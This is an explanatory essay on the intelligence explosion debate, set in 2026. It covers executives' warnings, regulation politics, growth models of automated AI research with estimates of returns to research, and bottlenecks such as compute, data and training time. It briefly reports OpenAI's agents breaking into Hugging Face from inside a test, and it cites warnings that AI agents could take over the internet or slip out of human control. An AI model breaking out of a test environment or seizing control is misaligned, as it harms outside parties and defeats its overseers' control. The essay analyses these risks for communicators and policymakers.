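The claim about light regulation fits 2023 better than 2026. In the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026), President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismiss the danger, and Trump defends light regulation. Amodei, by contrast, asked for independent monitors and committed Anthropic to having them. Critics now suspect the AI companies of seeking rules they can control. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told the newspaper that OpenAI and Anthropic had grown large enough to encourage regulation, control its content and so prevent competition. In an interview, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), the AI researcher Timnit Gebru called the companies' proposals "a ploy for regulatory capture", meaning control of the rules by those they are supposed to restrain, and said governments should hold the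 companies liable under existing law.

Statements from the autumn of 2026 show that some of the warnings came from people with nothing to sell, according to reports in the Los Angeles Times, Common Dreams and The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm*. Otherwise, these suspicions would be hard to answer.

| Speaker | Company post | On the danger | On what to do |
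|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Head of Anthropic | Within 6 to 12 months, AI agents might be able to take over the internet | Slow down together, under outside monitors |
| Alexandr Wang | Head of AI at Meta | People could lose control of AI that improves itself | Depart from the "default path", with no promise that Meta will slow down |
| Jensen Huang | Head of Nvidia | Doomsday scenarios are unfounded | Continue, with better defences against cyberattacks |
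| Geoffrey Hinton | None since leaving Google in 2023 | A 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity | Congress should act within about a year |
| Will Fithian, statistician at Berkeley | None | Agrees with the thrust of Wang's warning | Stop training new frontier models now and negotiate with China |

People who work for AI companies and people who don't describe much the same danger, so commercial interest can't be the whole explanation for the belief. The joint paper by Chan and colleagues, signed by people from both groups, shows the same agreement. O'Sullivan would reply that universities are not fully independent either, because industry and philanthropists worried about superintelligence pay for much of the research. That is a fair warning about younger researchers whose careers depend on such grants, but it is less convincing about Hinton, who was already famous and left Google so that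 he could speak more freely. The two groups differ more over the remedy. Fithian pointed out that Wang never said Meta would stop, or that the government should make it stop.

Self-interest can also lead people to deny a danger. Price recalls the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that seals in its rockets might fail in the cold. He advises decision-makers to expect attacks on the motives of people who give unwelcome warnings. A slowdown would hurt Huang's chip sales, so his reassurance deserves as much suspicion as Amodei's alarm.

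None of this affects how likely an explosion is, since a company can profit from a true prediction. The interest argument mainly helps communicators assess proposed remedies. When an executive proposes a rule, a journalist can ask who chooses the auditors, whether a small competitor could afford to comply, and whether the rule covers products already on sale, which the 2023 commitments did not.

### Inevitability

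O'Sullivan argues that repetition can make a speculative future seem inevitable. He writes that since the mid-twentieth century, researchers have kept promising that human-level AI is a couple of decades away. That is soon enough to justify investment now, but too far off for anyone to have to answer for the prediction yet. If people accept that the technology is coming, they stop asking whether anyone should build it. Money and talent then go into building it, which helps the prediction come true. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* likewise accuses the industry of treating technical progress almost as a law of nature.

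The wording of well-known predictions partly supports this. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in Situational Awareness that "before we know it, we would have superintelligence on our hands", a sentence in which nobody decides anything. Ball, who is much more cautious about an explosion, does name who is responsible. He opens his essay on self-improvement by saying that America's leading AI companies have begun to automate their research. But in the next sentence he writes that the pace of automation "will grow", without mentioning that managers have to approve it and legislatures could object.

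Other writers use the same vocabulary but leave the decision open. Chan and colleagues put "what if" in their title and propose a speed limit, which would make no sense if the outcome were fixed. Big Technology calls AI that improves itself a research goal, "not an inevitability". Wang announced that superintelligence "is arriving", then in the same post urged his industry to question the assumption that it was inevitable.

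The word "explosion" doesn't have to make people fatalistic. People prevent gas explosions with inspections and shut-off valves, and an aircraft takes off because a pilot decides that it should. Sentences encourage fatalism when they leave out the people making the decisions. "AI will soon start improving itself" sounds like a forecast of something no one controls. "Three companies plan to let AI run most of their research, and no law requires them to tell anyone" describes the same prospect and makes clear whom listeners can question.

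Warnings about speed still have a place, because a feedback loop might be hard to stop once it was running, and a communicator who promised that people could always step in later would mislead the audience. Companies choose how much research to automate, and governments choose whether to inspect it, before such a loop begins. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* makes a useful comparison with the year-2000 computer bug. Some people predicted an apocalypse, but the fault had identifiable causes, and programmers did a great deal of work to repair it. A warning that treats AI as this kind of problem is better than a prophecy because it directs attention to the work that needs to be done.

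### Starting from harms people already see

Some people who fear an intelligence explosion have concluded from these criticisms that they should begin with harms an audience already recognises and build support for rules that also cover automated AI R&D. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes this case with the example of an Ohio family in which the father is uneasy about AI at his office, a data centre is going up behind the local school, and nobody knows what the teenager is doing on ChatGPT. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that warns about extinction, wants campaigners to seek out people worried about their children or data centres, and calls such subjects "side roads" to his main concern. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First describes jobs, surveillance and data centres as symptoms of a disease, which he identifies as a group of investors and executives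 whom nobody can hold to account.

Some evidence suggests that opening with present harms suits the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises when messages deal with harms close to people's own lives. A protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew at most a couple of hundred people.

The commentator Anton Leicht objects that a movement that takes on every AI issue will drop extinction risk when it comes time to write laws. He argues that a moratorium on data centres or a child safety bill can attract supporters without being good policy on the most dangerous systems. McCoy answers that Congress will legislate anyway, and that whoever has organised will shape the laws. Both could be right, so it matters which rules the movement asks for.

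| Rule | Present harm it addresses | Would it cover automated AI R&D? |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors inside AI companies | Faults that companies know about and customers don't | Yes, if auditors may inspect systems that only staff use |
| Compulsory incident reports | Chatbots that harm children, fraud | Yes, if incidents inside the company count |
| Proof of safety before deployment | Unreliable hiring or policing software | Only if "deployment" includes internal use |
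| Liability for damage | Losses to users and bystanders | Partly: it discourages carelessness but pays out after the damage |
| Moratorium on new data centres | Pollution, demand for power | Partly: it limits computing power for experiments, but existing centres keep running |
| Workers' say over management by software | Surveillance and automatic dismissal | Hardly, except for AI companies' own staff |
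| Classroom bans, bias audits of hiring tools | Harm to pupils and job applicants | No |
| Speed limit on capabilities, isolated networks for AI research | Few | Yes, and this is their main purpose |

The rule about deployment is the easiest to get wrong. O'Sullivan lists it among his proposals, along with international limits on the most dangerous research, so critics of superintelligence talk and people who fear an explosion could campaign for it together. But a company can use a new model for its own research for months before selling it. A law that applies only at release would protect job applicants from a faulty hiring tool, but it would not cover the internal research that could lead to an intelligence explosion.

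Liability may also work better for present harms than for an intelligence explosion. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from inside a test, and Hugging Face, as an outside victim, could in principle sue. If an explosion gave one company far more power than the government overseeing it, victims might not be able to collect damages.

A campaign that starts from present harms therefore needs to decide early which clauses it will not trade away. For someone who cares about an explosion, the most important clause extends inspection and reporting to internal use. Campaigners can explain it without mentioning an explosion, since parents who want to know what a company found when it tested its chatbot also need an inspector who can look inside the company. But campaigners would have to be open about their other reason for wanting the clause. If they hid from people at a meeting about a school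 that they were mainly worried about extinction, the company's lobbyists would make sure those people found out, and they could reasonably feel used.

Talking about present harms will never win support for some rules. No present harm gives the Ohio family a reason to want a speed limit on AI capabilities or a research network cut off from the internet. Anyone who wants those measures has to argue openly that AI research might accelerate beyond control and persuade people that this is likely enough to justify them.

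## Would AI research speed itself up?

The case for a speed limit on AI capabilities is strongest if progress would accelerate once AI systems did the research. That would happen only if the AI workforce grew faster than the work needed for each improvement.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine a set of computers that can run only one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two researchers.

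Suppose the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps growing. Suppose instead that the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later doubling takes 50% more papers than the one before. Two researchers finish the second doubling in a month and a half, four researchers finish the third in about five weeks, and progress speeds up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

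Eth and Davidson express this with *r*, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total amount of research doubles. Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. In the example, *r* is about 0.6 when progress slows and about 1.7 when it accelerates.

### The growth model

Most specialists use a more general model, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in whole economies. Ord applies it to AI:

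rate of improvement in *A* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

The sign ^ means "to the power of". *A* is the efficiency of AI software, *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort, since people working at the same time may make the same discovery or get in each other's way. Doubling the output takes twice as many researchers if λ is 1, and four times as many if λ is 0.5.

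The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of *A* = δ × *L*^λ ÷ *A*^β

If β is 1, a team of fixed size that improves its software by 20% a year will manage only 10% a year once the software is twice as efficient. Jones suggested that technology had nevertheless kept growing exponentially because it also allowed the population to grow, which supplied more researchers.

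Better AI software would supply researchers much more directly. If AI systems do all the research, the amount of labour is the available computing power, *C*, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, *A*. Replacing *L* with *C* × *A* in the first equation gives:

rate of improvement in *A* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1+λ−β)

A software-driven explosion needs no new chips, so the model keeps *C* constant. The rate of improvement is then proportional to *A*^(1+λ−β), and the percentage growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the percentage growth rate rises as the software improves. If they are equal, it stays constant. If λ is smaller, it falls, although the software still gets better.

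Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months and λ is 1, so that no effort goes to waste. The table shows how many months each doubling takes for three values of β.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ − β | 0.5 | 0 | −0.3 |
| λ ÷ β | 2 | 1 | 0.77 |
| First doubling | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second doubling | 8.5 | 12 | 14.8 |
| Third doubling | 6 | 12 | 18.2 |
| Fourth doubling | 4.2 | 12 | 22.4 |
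| Fifth doubling | 3 | 12 | 27.6 |
| All five | about 34 | 60 | about 95 |

Five doublings make the software 32 times as efficient. The five doublings take less than three years if β is 0.5 and almost eight years if β is 1.3.

Specialists use the letter *r* for two different quantities. Ord uses it for the exponent 1+λ−β, while Chan and colleagues, like Eth and Davidson, use it for the ratio λ ÷ β. Both equal 1 when λ equals β, so either one shows whether progress accelerates. Otherwise they usually differ. When β is 0.5 in the table, for example, the exponent is 1.5 but the ratio is 2. Two published values of *r* are therefore comparable only if they follow the same definition. From here on, *r* means the ratio, which is the more common usage.

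### Estimating *r* from past research

AI has never done all of its own research, so specialists estimate *r* from years when people did the research. They compare how fast software improved with how fast the research effort grew. If software efficiency doubled three times while the research effort doubled twice, *r* would be 1.5.

The estimates that Chan and colleagues rely on come from *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), an article for the research organisation Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill took existing estimates of how fast software had improved in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, and used the number of papers published in each field as a stand-in for research effort. They then applied a statistical method that starts with a wide range of possible values and uses the data to narrow it.

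Their central values for *r* lie between 1.2 and 1.9, all high enough for progress to accelerate, but the uncertainty is large. For language models, the central value is 1.89, and their method gives a 90% chance that *r* lies between 1.07 and 3.21. The 90% range is 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, so the data in those two fields are also compatible with progress that fades.

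The ranges don't cover every source of error. Papers are a poor measure of the research behind a language model, partly because fields borrow from one another. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, uses a technique inspired by computer vision research, which a count of language papers leaves out. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress for each field, so they had to assume the rate was constant. The data also come from years when computing power was growing fast. Some software improvements, including the transformer, bring large gains only with a lot of computing power, so *r* could be lower if the supply of chips stopped growing.

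Ho and Whitfill's second method doesn't depend on papers. It uses OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on computing power since late 2022. Their figures imply that software efficiency doubled about 1.6 times a year while the combined research input doubled about 1.7 times, which puts *r* just below 1. This estimate is probably too low because it ignores academic research, which contributes ideas but has grown more slowly. Ho and Whitfill add that if experiments need computing power as well as researchers, all their estimates should be about a third as large, which would put them all below 1.

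Eth and Davidson looked at a wider range of software, citing central values from earlier work by Epoch AI that include 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method for planning problems) and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles. Most of this software has little in common with a language model. Their best guess for AI research as a whole was an *r* of about 1 to 4, which they lowered to about 0.5–2 to account for a fixed stock of chips. They concluded that a software-driven explosion was "at least decently likely" after full automation, if people didn't prevent it.

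*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by the GovAI researcher Tadepalli (2026), gives the newest estimate of *r*. Most earlier work measured the computing power needed to *train* a system of a given ability, but the number of automated researchers depends on the computing power needed to *run* a system after training. Tadepalli relied mainly on the rate of decline in the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, along with three estimates based on training. On this measure, efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. The resulting *r* is 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52.

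These estimates make acceleration after full automation a serious possibility, but they don't establish that it would happen. They also depend heavily on how fast AI companies have improved efficiency, which the companies could measure much better than outsiders can. Tadepalli calculates that learning this rate precisely would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software-driven explosion occurs in the model, compared with 24% for learning all the other inputs together.

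### From *r* to a tenfold speed-up

Chan and colleagues conclude from Ho and Whitfill's figures that AI progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. The calculation, in their supplementary materials, uses averages over the three fields of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of software efficiency therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long.

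The first doubling is assumed to take 4.5 months, the recent pace for training efficiency. The growth rate rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings, and nine doublings take about 17 months.

The calculation starts when AI does all AI R&D. It assumes that *r* stays the same and that shortages of computing power and data don't slow the work. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that *r* must eventually fall below 1, because AI will reach physical limits. For progress to become ten times as fast, the software would have to become about 360 times as efficient, so those limits would have to be a long way off.

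Another assumption is that doubling training efficiency is equivalent to having twice as many researchers. Chan and colleagues make this assumption but call it potentially questionable. Training efficiency produces more capable systems rather than more copies of them, and the effect could be larger than assumed, since one brilliant researcher may achieve what no number of mediocre ones could. Most estimates also leave out improvements developers make after the main training, such as better ways for a model to use tools, and including them could raise *r*.

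The value of 1.40 for λ is hard to believe, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.6, even though some of them will duplicate each other's work. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic but hope that the ratio of λ to β is still about right. That ratio may be enough to judge whether progress would accelerate, but how fast it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ is reduced to 1 and the ratio stays the same, the difference falls from 0.39 to 0.28, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17.

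The time required also grows quickly as *r* approaches 1. The table shows the same calculation for several values of *r*, with λ at 1 and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months.

| *r* | Doublings before progress is ten times as fast | Gain in software efficiency by then | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.89 (language models) | about 7 | 130-fold | 14 to 15 months |
| 1.39 (average of three fields) | about 12 | 4,000-fold | 23 months |
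| 1.2 | about 20 | 1 million-fold | 3 years |
| 1.07 (Tadepalli) | about 51 | 2 quadrillion-fold | over 7 years |

Software is very unlikely to become two quadrillion times as efficient on the same chips. An *r* of 1.07 therefore means that progress would accelerate, but not that it would become ten times as fast. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, but an explosion that compresses years into months needs either an *r* well above 1 or a large initial jump in pace.

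Such a jump is possible, but the calculation starts from today's pace and so leaves it out. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one test of AI research ability, models used about half a million tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million.

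That estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computation to run than today's systems. Eth and Davidson warn that the first systems able to do all the work might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thinking. Ten million copies would then do only as much as a few thousand people. They expect the computation needed to fall soon afterwards, and suggest that software efficiency might then double every month or two, compared with an estimated six months or so in early 2025.

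If the first doubling took one month and *r* were 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Specialists call this a "fizzle" because progress slows, but the software would still become about 30 times as efficient in less than a year. Eth and Davidson think this might roughly match a year of today's progress from software, better chips and higher spending combined. If *r* were 3, the next three doublings would take 19, 12 and less than eight days.

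### Whether the loop already sustains itself

All these estimates of *r* describe what might happen after full automation. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask instead whether AI already improves AI research enough that progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no more staff or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

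They measure AI systems with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined test score. They roughly calculate that the loop sustains itself if each one-point rise in the score makes AI R&D at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest that the increase has been about 9% per point since companies introduced coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision.

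The loop therefore appears too weak to sustain itself for now. But Cunningham and colleagues find ample evidence that the 9% figure has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their comparison depends on engineers' own estimates of how much faster they work, so the gap between 9% and 15% is imprecise and a poor basis for predicting when acceleration would become self-sustaining.

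Researchers also use "intelligence explosion" for different events. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for AI capabilities becoming infinite within a finite time, while Chan and colleagues use it for years' worth of advances arriving within months. Someone could confidently reject the first prediction and still expect the second.

### Why infinite growth needs ever shorter loops

The idea of infinite capability comes from the growth model itself. When β is 0.5 in the worked example, the doublings take 12 months, 8.5 months, 6 months and so on, so even infinitely many would take no more than 41 months in total. On a graph, this hyperbolic growth approaches a vertical line (a vertical asymptote) at 41 months.

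The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simpler case in 1985. Computers were doubling in speed about every two years. Solomonoff imagined that AI took over the work of improving them, so that each doubling in speed also made the AI work twice as fast. The first doubling would take two years, the next one year, and the next half a year. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so computers would become infinitely fast after four years.

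Ord points out that the growth equation behind such curves wrongly treats each improvement as if it immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, AI systems have to design, train and test a successor before it can contribute. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, borrowing a term from epidemiology for the time between one person's infection and the infections that person causes.

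If each loop takes at least some minimum time, such as a day, only a limited number of loops can happen before any given date. Each loop adds a finite amount of capability, however large, so capability on that date must also be finite.

Growth can still be very fast. Suppose each loop takes three months and increases the software's efficiency by the square of its current value. Software that starts with an efficiency of 2 reaches 6 after one loop, then 42, then 1,806, and more than 3 million after a year. This is much faster than exponential growth, although the generation time never changes. The continuous equation for the same rule has a vertical asymptote a month and a half after the start, before the first loop has finished.

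Ord's singularity theorem gives two conditions for a vertical asymptote, and both are necessary:

- **The Zeno condition.** Generation times must shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many loops to fit into a finite time. The name refers to the Greek philosopher Zeno, whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps.
- **The boundlessness condition.** The total improvement must have no upper limit.

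Solomonoff's series meets the Zeno condition. Loops that take a year, half a year, a third of a year and a quarter of a year do not, because their sum eventually exceeds any number of years. Reaching an asymptote therefore depends more on shortening the loops than on increasing the gain per loop. Even huge gains can't produce an asymptote with the slower series, but adding the same small amount each time is enough if the loops shrink as quickly as Solomonoff's.

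Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. AI might take only seconds to redesign the program that surrounds a model, but repeated redesigns would soon stop helping if the model stayed the same. Training a leading model takes months, and designing a successor to today's chip-printing machines could take decades. Eth and Davidson are more optimistic about training. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could use part of the gain to train a model with ten times as much effective computing power and the rest to finish in a third of the time. That would shorten the loop considerably, though it would probably still have some minimum length.

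Ord therefore considers it plausible that an explosion would go through several stages. Progress starts at the exponential pace that human researchers set. As AI takes over the research, the loop gets shorter and growth accelerates, possibly dramatically, but without ever heading towards infinity. Once the loop can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential pace. Eventually the room for improvement runs out and capability levels off.

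An intelligence explosion doesn't need an asymptote to be dangerous. Ord gives the example of AI making research ten times as fast and then keeping that pace, so that every year would bring a decade of progress.

### More researchers or better ones

In the equations, *A* measures how efficiently the software runs, so when it doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability. Ord points out that this models an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence. He suggests treating the model as a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent whenever that helped more.

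Ho and Whitfill are less sure which way the correction would go. Infinite copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably change very little, so making AI more intelligent might matter far more than running more copies of it. But intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would lower *r*. Nobody has good data on how much research a "twice as intelligent" AI system would do, and there is no agreement on what that phrase would mean.

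Tadepalli tries to separate quantity from quality. He finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, as some number could if all researchers were interchangeable. His model therefore tracks two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research a unit of computing power produces on tasks that AI can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do.

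An intelligence explosion requires both AI's efficiency and its capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit how fast research can go. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks, so each gets less.

Tadepalli estimates capability from the length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Each time that length doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the research work that previously needed people. The returns for capability are 3.45, and anything above 1 is enough. But the 95% range is again very wide, from 0.60 to 8.22. The returns for efficiency look weaker, at 1.07.

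Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the published evidence. Both kinds of progress were fast enough in 49% of them. In another 37%, only efficiency improved too slowly. Tadepalli warns that the 49% figure isn't the probability of an explosion. It depends on the model and the chosen ranges, and the model leaves out any shortage of computing power for training and experiments.

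An explosion in one measure may also happen without similar gains in other abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow capabilities, such as improving scores on AI research tests, and the broad ones that most jobs require. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones. Ord makes a similar point about measuring AI by the length of tasks it can complete. A system that never made mistakes on the tasks in METR's collection would have an infinite score. It would be perfectly reliable at certain kinds of computer work but might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

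### What a communicator can claim

The mathematics supports an "if" statement, which could be put to a general audience this way: "If AI becomes able to do all the work of AI research, progress could keep getting faster even without new chips. The best estimates are too close to the dividing line for anyone to know whether it would." This wording requires no algebra and would remain accurate if the next estimate of *r* were 0.9 or 1.3.

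The claim of a tenfold speed-up in a year and a half needs its conditions in the same sentence. A journalist could write that progress might become ten times as fast within about 18 months of full automation, if past returns to research continued and no shortages got in the way. Without "of full automation", readers would count the 18 months from today. The models don't support "AI will improve itself without limit", since the specialists whose curves rise to infinity expect something to stop the growth. Nor do the models support the word "inevitable", because small differences in λ and β change the outcome.

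Reporters should also be careful with announcements that an explosion has begun. If a company's measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, but Ord shows that this alone doesn't imply that the measure would reach infinity in a finite time. Measurements over a limited period also can't prove that the acceleration will continue or rule out a later acceleration. The shape of the growth also depends on the scale. The usual rating for chess programs has risen roughly in a straight line, but the odds of beating a fixed opponent, which the rating expresses as a logarithm, have risen exponentially. A reporter can ask what the company measured, on what scale, and whether other measures moved with it.

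The models also indicate which figures legislators should ask companies to report. Ord suggests generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning, and Tadepalli's results are a reason to measure efficiency in the newest AI models.

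## What could hold an explosion back, and how far automation has come

The growth models built around *r* treat research labour as the only input to AI progress. But researchers also need computers to run experiments, data to train models on, and time for training runs to finish. If one of these ran short, a company could have millions of automated researchers and still progress at a modest pace. Chan and colleagues examined the main limits and found the evidence on them mixed, indirect or missing.

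### Computing power for experiments

Someone who thinks of a better training method has to try it out, usually by training a model with it. Such trials take up most of the compute that AI companies spend on R&D. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its R&D compute for experiments and about 10% for final training runs, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If OpenAI had a thousand times as many researchers but the same number of chips, many of them would have to wait to run their experiments.

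How much this matters depends on whether careful thought can replace experiments. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, research effort can keep growing through extra labour alone, but if it is below 1, a fixed supply of compute limits how far it can grow.

Suppose compute and labour matter equally at the start, and a company multiplies its research labour by 1,000 without adding chips. Its effective research effort would rise about 330-fold if σ were 2.58, about 32-fold if σ were 1, and just under twofold if σ were 0.5. With a σ of 0.5, no amount of extra labour could more than double it.

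In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. In their basic model, this is evidence that compute can replace labour, and the estimated σ is 2.58.

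They then changed one assumption, making a company's research depend on how many near-full-size experiments it can afford. The reason is that a trial on a small model may reveal little about what works in the largest ones. The largest models grew so quickly that the cost of a near-full-size experiment rose faster than wages, even though compute got cheaper. Yet the companies devoted a growing share of their spending to compute. Buyers who spend a larger share on something as it gets more expensive probably can't do without it. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

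The same data therefore support opposite conclusions. With a σ of 2.58, a software-driven explosion is possible if the returns to research are high enough. With a σ near zero, an explosion would require ideas to get *easier* to find as software improved, and then a fixed team of human researchers could set one off by itself. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible. More efficient software would not relieve the shortage of compute for experiments either. It would increase effective compute equally for experiments and for the largest models, so the number of near-full-size experiments would stay the same.

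Neither estimate is solid. For lack of better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training, every year. They took that ratio from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, but Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year implies that research used nine times as much compute as training. Being wrong by the same factor every year wouldn't matter, because σ depends on changes over time. But Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that if the true ratio shifted, the estimate near zero could be badly wrong. The higher estimate is also less robust than they suggest. It stayed above 1 in most of their checks, but another way of calculating compute prices lowered it to 0.89.

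The most promising way around the compute limit is to learn more from small experiments. Developers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size were just as informative, a company could run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-size test. But to escape the limit, AI researchers would have to keep improving these predictions as the largest models grew. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson, who thinks an explosion is quite possible, still called limited compute "the strongest objection" to a software-driven one.

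A shortage of compute for training could also hold progress back, because some improvements help mainly in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining efficiency has improved about 1.5-fold a year in small models and 2.5-fold a year in the largest. Automated researchers might therefore find methods that help little until more compute is available. The world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year, but local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

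AI companies could reduce the uncertainty about how much the need for experiments limits progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then comparing their progress. It would be easier to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Until someone does this, the evidence doesn't settle whether a shortage of chips would prevent an explosion.

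### Data

Language models learned most of what they know from text people put on the internet. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of such text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. People can also write demonstrations for a model to copy, but they may struggle to demonstrate work better than any person can do.

Reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check partly gets around this. It has worked well in mathematics and coding, and it also suits much of AI research, because an AI agent can quickly test whether a change to a training program helped.

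Cunningham and colleagues discuss AI researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most of the progress credited to better algorithms actually comes from better data. Some of these gains seem to be available only once, since developers can't keep removing the same junk from web pages. But AI systems could help design new practice problems indefinitely.

Ege Erdil, whose start-up Mechanize creates data for automating software engineering, told Transformer that compute was a serious limit. He has argued too that the real world contains an enormous amount of detail that nobody can work out by reasoning alone. Davidson replies that AI companies already produce the data most relevant to AI research, namely examples of people doing it. Both could be right, since AI might improve very quickly at AI research while its progress in medicine or management still depended on slow experience.

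It is still unclear how well training on problems that are quick to check prepares a model for work that takes a long time to judge. A program can test whether new code runs faster, but a research director may need a year to find out whether a project was worth starting.

### Tasks that resist automation

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do the part that used to take 90. People still need ten days for the rest, so the project can't go more than ten times as fast, which is the limit in Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks. If AI works ten times as fast as people, its part takes nine days and the whole project takes 19, which is only about five times as fast.

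| Share of the original working time that AI takes over | Speed-up if AI works ten times as fast | Speed-up if AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8-fold | 2-fold |
| 90% | 5.3-fold | 10-fold |
| 99% | 9.2-fold | 100-fold |

The tenfold ceiling lasts only while people still have ten days of work to do. If AI takes over five of those days, the ceiling rises to twentyfold. In Tadepalli's model, research tasks depend on one another, so excellent coding can't make up for poor choices of experiment, but the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as AI improves. The ceiling therefore prevents an explosion only if the last few tasks take a long time to automate.

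The percentages in the table are shares of working time. If AI can do 90% of the tasks on a list, but the remaining 10% used to take half of everyone's time, the work can go at most twice as fast.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) classified what the company's researchers' coding agents produced between January and August. The agents' output grew in every category of research work, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of it. People still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Agents also needed help with longer tasks. Over the previous six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

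AI could also run out of improvements in the areas where it is strongest. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs a model's calculations on a chip. If that code is already half as efficient as it could possibly be, AI can at most double its efficiency. AI might make many such gains quickly and then slow down, unless it had also learned to make the harder ones. An outside observer could easily mistake the early, rapid gains for the beginning of an explosion.

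No one has good data on which tasks will take longest to automate. Chan and colleagues think that these tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough, but their argument is theoretical.

### Steps that take a fixed time

Training a leading model can take three months or more, and adding researchers doesn't by itself shorten the run. If every improvement needed a new training run of that length, there could be at most four generations of models a year. Two years of advances then couldn't fit into two months, because training even one generation would take longer than that.

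Companies can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving a model after its main training, for example by giving it more practice or better tools. They can also make training more efficient, so that a model reaches a given ability sooner. Whitfill and Wu mention that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind AI agent that searches for better algorithms, cut a language model's training time by 1%, which would save about a day on a three-month run. An explosion would need far larger savings, or a long series of improvements to already-trained models. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far either approach can go.

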